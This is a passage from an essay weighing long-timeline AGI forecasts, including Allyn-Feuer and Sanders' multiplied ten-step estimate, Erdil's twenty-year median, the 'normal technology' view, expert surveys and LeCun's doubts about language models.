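The product is 0.4%. The method is misleading because few of these numbers look extreme. Someone who gives each of ten steps a 65% chance thinks every step is more likely than not, but the product is 1.3%. Even at 90% each, the result is only 35%.

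Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their framework gives a low number just because it multiplies many probabilities together. Their example of this mistake is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, but a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake by making each probability conditional on the steps before it. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, would be much lower if they didn't assume the world was already on the way to AGI. They also ran the same framework for 2100 and got 41%, which shows that it can produce a high number when there is more time.

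This defence is better than most critics of the essay acknowledge, but it works only if AGI needs all ten steps and nothing outside the list could speed up its development.

### Which steps could AGI skip?

The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require it to be doing that work at scale by 2043. Under their definition, a human-level AI that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. Sanders later said the odds of AGI in a looser sense were much higher than 0.4%.

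One reader pointed out that the contest's organisers cared mainly about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and that a dangerous AI might need neither low running costs nor robots. Removing those two steps raises the essay's estimate to 4%, and also removing the growth in chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders replied that the essay used the definition the contest supplied. He is right about the rules, but anyone who quotes the essay as giving AGI less than a 1% chance makes the same mistake as readers who treat a date for an automated coder as a date for TAI, except that this one makes timelines look longer rather than shorter.

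The requirement that AI learn faster than humans is harder to defend. A critic pointed out that people learn to do research in about twenty years, and that a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once. Sanders replied that if somebody builds AGI in 2038, only four years remain to train it for everything else, and that some skills need slow feedback from the real world. His main example was driving, which computers were learning more slowly than teenagers.

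The essay has some independent evidence for this kind of caution. It lists 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive, and grades 27 as too optimistic. The other four weren't yet due. Eight of the 31 came from the head of Tesla, so the list contains fewer independent failures than it seems to. It still shows how long a machine can take to go from an impressive demonstration to reliable work.

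### Good luck is missing from the list

The critic who questioned the learning step also compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random scores is above average. Someone who requires every score to be above average will multiply one half by itself five times and get 3%. The right answer is 50%, because a high score can make up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips.

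Sanders said again that the probabilities were conditional. But conditional probabilities don't help if AGI can arrive without one of the steps. The essay allows for some trade-offs, since its estimate for chips and power covers a wide range of possible computing needs, but it treats all the other steps as necessary.

Half of the ten steps also concern disasters that could delay AGI, but the list has no lucky events that could bring it forward. Another critic suggested adding three: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive superhuman AI that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on course for AGI by 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, it rises to about 3%.

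The critic admitted that these events might not be enough, because a world that is off course could be off by decades. Still, Sanders accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer had given such events no explicit probability, and that including them would be very reasonable and give much higher numbers. He also accepted that their war estimate might depend too much on Taiwan, which made almost all advanced AI chips in 2023. If chip production grows as much as an earlier step assumes, the new factories will probably be spread over more countries.

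### How much does a brain compute?

The lowest number in the table, 16% for running costs, depends on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times too expensive to run that much computation for $25 an hour, and they expect its cost-efficiency to improve at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years. The software would therefore have to do a person's work with roughly a thousandth of the computation a brain uses.

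Other estimates are far lower. Cotra's report used 10^15 operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated about 10^16 in 1999 and combined this with Moore's Law to predict human-level AI for 2029. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, replacing his figure with 10^20 or 10^21 would delay that date by 27 to 33 years, so a biological anchor can produce a long timeline as easily as a short one.

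Self-driving cars offer a rough check on the essay's estimate. If driving takes 1% of a human brain, the estimate implies that it needs at least 10^18 FLOP per second. A critic thought that the cars of 2023 used about 10^14, or ten thousand times less. Those cars could already carry passengers around parts of San Francisco. Sanders called this an excellent argument but noted that the cars still handled unusual situations badly and that fixing this might take orders of magnitude more computation.

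He also said that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% probability of cheap running costs. That would raise the final probability only to between 0.6% and 0.9%. Even if cheap running costs were certain, the final probability would be 2.5%. Multiplying the list of probabilities therefore does more to keep the result low than the brain estimate does.

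The essay does very well on disclosure. It gives every number in a table, explains why multiplication produces low answers and points readers to a calculator where they can enter their own numbers. But it leaves out good luck, and a reader could change all ten probabilities without discovering the omission. Including good luck could multiply the result by eight to more than thirty, and the essay offers no separate support for leaving it out. The omission is a hidden assumption by the same standard that critics apply to short timelines.

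### Erdil's three doubts

Ege Erdil (2025) gives a more moderate forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, with a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work. He calls this aggressive compared with what most people expect, and notes that economists such as William Nordhaus still think the wait might be more than a century.

A twenty-year median doesn't imply a low near-term probability. If Erdil's 80% interval ran from 10 to 40 years, the chance in the first ten years would be 10%. If the interval were proportionally as wide as Ord's, the chance would be about 30%. People on both sides call a twenty-year median a long timeline, yet it might justify much of the same preparation as a short one.

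His case rests on three doubts about the arguments for faster arrival. He sees no trend that would lead to AI automating everything within two or three years. He also doubts that AI could set off an explosive acceleration just by improving software, without many more chips, and readers of his essay took this to be his most important disagreement with Kokotajlo. Finally, he expects Moravec's paradox to cause serious trouble for AI agents. The paradox is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess.

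The history of booms gives some support to the first doubt. Erdil's example is the dot-com bubble, when anyone who extended the trend without asking what was driving it would have been misled. A supporter of his view adds that compute for AI has grown so fast partly because chipmakers turned from other customers to AI companies, a shift that can't continue indefinitely. That is a reason to expect slower growth eventually, but we can't infer from it which decade the slowdown will come in.

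Later evidence has tested his doubt about acceleration the most. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That should move him towards earlier dates, but it doesn't refute him, since progress could double in speed and then slow for lack of experiments or data.

Moravec's paradox supports long timelines less than it seems to. It explains why impressive results in mathematics don't mean that AI can run an office, but forecasters still have to estimate how long the remaining abilities will take. Forecasts based on what AI can't yet do have a poor record. Epoch AI gives the example of a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who thought that computers could take over only work for which programmers could plan every contingency. Neural networks then learned to do many things that nobody had planned for. Allyn-Feuer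 and Sanders likewise listed GPT-4's limited ability to plan, reflect and search as reasons to doubt that its design would lead to AGI. Within two years, developers were selling models that worked through a problem at length before answering. Those models still make bad plans, but a limitation that looked fundamental in 2023 was partly due to how models were trained.

Erdil is open about all of this, and he comes from the same tradition as the people he disagrees with. He was lead author on a compute-based model of automation from Epoch AI. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, an Epoch AI podcast from March 2025, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett discussed why timelines differed even within their own team.

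His dates also depend heavily on the milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, ten to fifteen years after his median for remote work. Someone could therefore truthfully report either 2045 or 2060 as Erdil's timeline.

### Is AI like electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society slowly, as electricity did, with most of the delay coming after the invention. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a short notice of their essay, quotes their objection to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course, summarises it as predicting that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep AI under human control.

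In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages in the development and adoption of AI. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try the products, and finally people change how they work and live to suit them. Test scores measure progress in the first stage, and there can be a big gap between a good model and a useful product.

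This account has a lot of historical support. Factories at first used electric motors only to replace their steam engines, and took decades to redesign their buildings and working methods around electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that the business case for remote meetings was about as strong in 2019 as in 2023, but it took a pandemic for companies to reconsider their habits.

The length of the adoption delay matters a great deal, as does the length of the gap between expert-level AI and a transformed world. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone invents economy-transforming AI within ten years, with each year equally likely. If adoption then takes five years, the chance of a transformed economy within the decade falls to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept Ord's figure for the invention and still reject his conclusion about the decade.

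Some long-timeline forecasts assume that AI will spread at the speed of earlier technologies, because people and organisations have to change around it. That comparison may not hold, because an AI that matches expert engineers might help redesign the factory that bought it, which a motor couldn't do. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's merged code by November 2026. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is normal or continuous with past technologies.

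That objection is logically correct. If AI is unlike anything before it, past technologies can't show that adoption will be slow, but nothing in the past can show that it will be fast either. Slow adoption remains a reasonable starting assumption for hospitals, courts and building sites. That assumption is much less informative about AI research or an AI company's power over everyone else, which are the early effects that worry many proponents of short timelines.

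Narayanan and Kapoor state their reference class in the title of their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", so that assumption is not hidden. Their assumption that AI will do little to speed up its own adoption is more questionable, and it matters enough to need its own evidence.

### What does a median of 2050 mean?

Late dates can also come from surveys instead of arguments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the institute's tournament four years earlier, superforecasters were much more doubtful about AGI than AI experts were. They no longer look like the more sceptical group, although the panels and questions were different.

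Two choices in the question affect these dates. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than most companies would need to replace many of their staff. Asking about every occupation probably also makes the answers later, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

The question's condition has the opposite effect. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly these views would put only 40% on AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later. The institute states both the definition and the condition, but news reports can easily omit them and report only the year 2050.

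In another 2026 report, the institute says that recent benchmark results imply the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of AI progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems, AI did better than the median expert had forecast. The experts also underestimated AI progress in mathematics and general knowledge in 2022.

An expert who expected a 24-year wait for AGI, ending in 2050, and finds that progress is a third faster than expected would cut the wait to 18 years and arrive at 2044. But programming contests have clear rules and answers that a computer can check, and AGI may also require abilities that no benchmark measures. If those abilities account for half the wait and are still developing at the expected pace, the same correction moves the median only to 2047. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about benchmarks without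 being badly wrong about AGI, although someone who is surprised in the same direction year after year should start to doubt that unmeasured abilities account for so much of the wait.

The late median depends heavily on the assumption that good scores are weak evidence about how far away AGI is. An expert's date alone doesn't show whether they have reasons for that view or haven't thought about recent results.

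### LeCun's wrong road

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, says that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, a September 2026 article from the French outlet Alliancy. He has long argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works, which he thinks it can't do from text alone.

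If he is right, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive by extending the trends in language models. He disputes the premise, shared by Cotra, Davidson and *AI 2027*, that enough of something researchers already have will produce AGI.

LeCun's claim that language models won't lead to AGI doesn't include a date. Researchers could discover a better method next year, and the data centres would already be built. Suppose a reader gives LeCun a 50% chance of being right, and thinks AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within ten years if he is and a 50% chance if he isn't. The overall probability is about 33%. Being completely convinced by LeCun would lower it to 15%. To get it down to 2%, the reader would also have to believe that a replacement is a long way off, which the failings of language models can't establish.

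It is hard to say what result would count against LeCun's claim, because the meaning of "language model" keeps changing. The leading systems of 2026 still predict text, but companies also train them on images, train them by trial and error on tasks, and connect them to tools. If such a system matched people at everything, LeCun could credit the additions rather than the language model. He would have a point, as Cotra's defenders do when they count every breakthrough as algorithmic progress, but both replies make the claims they defend hard to disprove.

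A fair test of LeCun's claim would fix the terms in advance. He and a critic could agree, for example, that a system counts as a language model if most of its training compute goes into predicting text or into practising tasks with a model trained that way. They could then choose work that he thinks such a system will never do, such as managing a building project for six months or learning an unfamiliar physical job from a day's instruction. Another exam would be a poor choice, because a high score would settle very little either way. Success at the chosen work by 2030 would be strong evidence against his claim, while failure would be evidence for it if companies had kept enlarging these systems.

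### Where the two sides mirror each other

Several of the choices behind early forecasts have a close counterpart behind late ones:

| Choice | Makes the forecast earlier | Makes it later |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the prior | Steps up in compute | Calendar years |
| Reference class | The long-run speeding up of economic growth | Steam engines and electricity |
| Milestone | An automated coder at an AI company | Cheap AI and robots doing nearly all work |
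| Shape of the model | Doublings that each take less time than the last | A product of ten probabilities |
| Community | People who took up AI because they expected it soon | People who fear sounding strange |

Long-timeline and short-timeline forecasts are most alike in how much their results depend on the shape of the model. On Lifland's shrinking curve, almost any starting horizon leads to an early date. Similarly, almost any set of ordinary probabilities in a chain of ten steps gives a low overall probability. In both cases, readers can change the inputs freely and conclude that the result is robust.

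The problem of how to divide up ignorance also arises for long-timeline forecasts. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways the world could go without transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways it could go with it. Counting each as equally likely gives AGI a starting probability of 9%. They admit that someone who listed 20 routes to AGI and two failures could just as well start at 91%. They still think the first list is closer to the truth, because they can see more ways to fail.

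They also expect agreement among forecasters to strengthen their case. Averages of independent forecasts tend to be too cautious, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock made them more accurate by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. They say that, on his figures, a shared estimate of 20% might drop to 10% or 7%. This adjustment is justified only if the forecasters have different information. If sceptical essays all draw on the same history of slow technologies, their agreement deserves no more extra weight than that of ten people who have read Cotra.

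Long-timeline forecasts can be harder to check than short ones. Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon have mostly built detailed models, so critics can find the faulty curve or the wrong growth rate. People who expect it later because they think current systems are missing something often have no model to inspect. Short-timeline forecasts can also be tested sooner. *AI 2027* has already been graded several times, but nobody can grade a median of 2050 for a long time, which can make it look more reliable than it is.

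The most important difference is that doubt about one's own model changes a forecast near zero by a much larger factor than one in the middle. If a forecaster gives AGI a 0.4% probability but allows a 10% chance that the whole framework is wrong and the probability should be 20%, the overall figure rises to 2.4%, six times as high. If another forecaster says 40% and allows a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%, the result falls only to 36.5%. The broad-uncertainty argument is right about very low forecasts, but it is less useful for choosing between 10% and 40%, since either could remain reasonable after allowing for that kind of doubt.

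Arguments for short timelines are still flawed even if arguments for long timelines have the same faults. A chain of unnecessary steps in one essay is no reason to believe in a shrinking curve in another, and the two opposite errors may differ in size. If a reader rejected both, along with every other unsupported premise, the resulting probability would depend on what the reader thinks current systems can do, how quickly they are improving, and how much of the remaining work existing tests fail to measure. It wouldn't necessarily fall halfway between the two.
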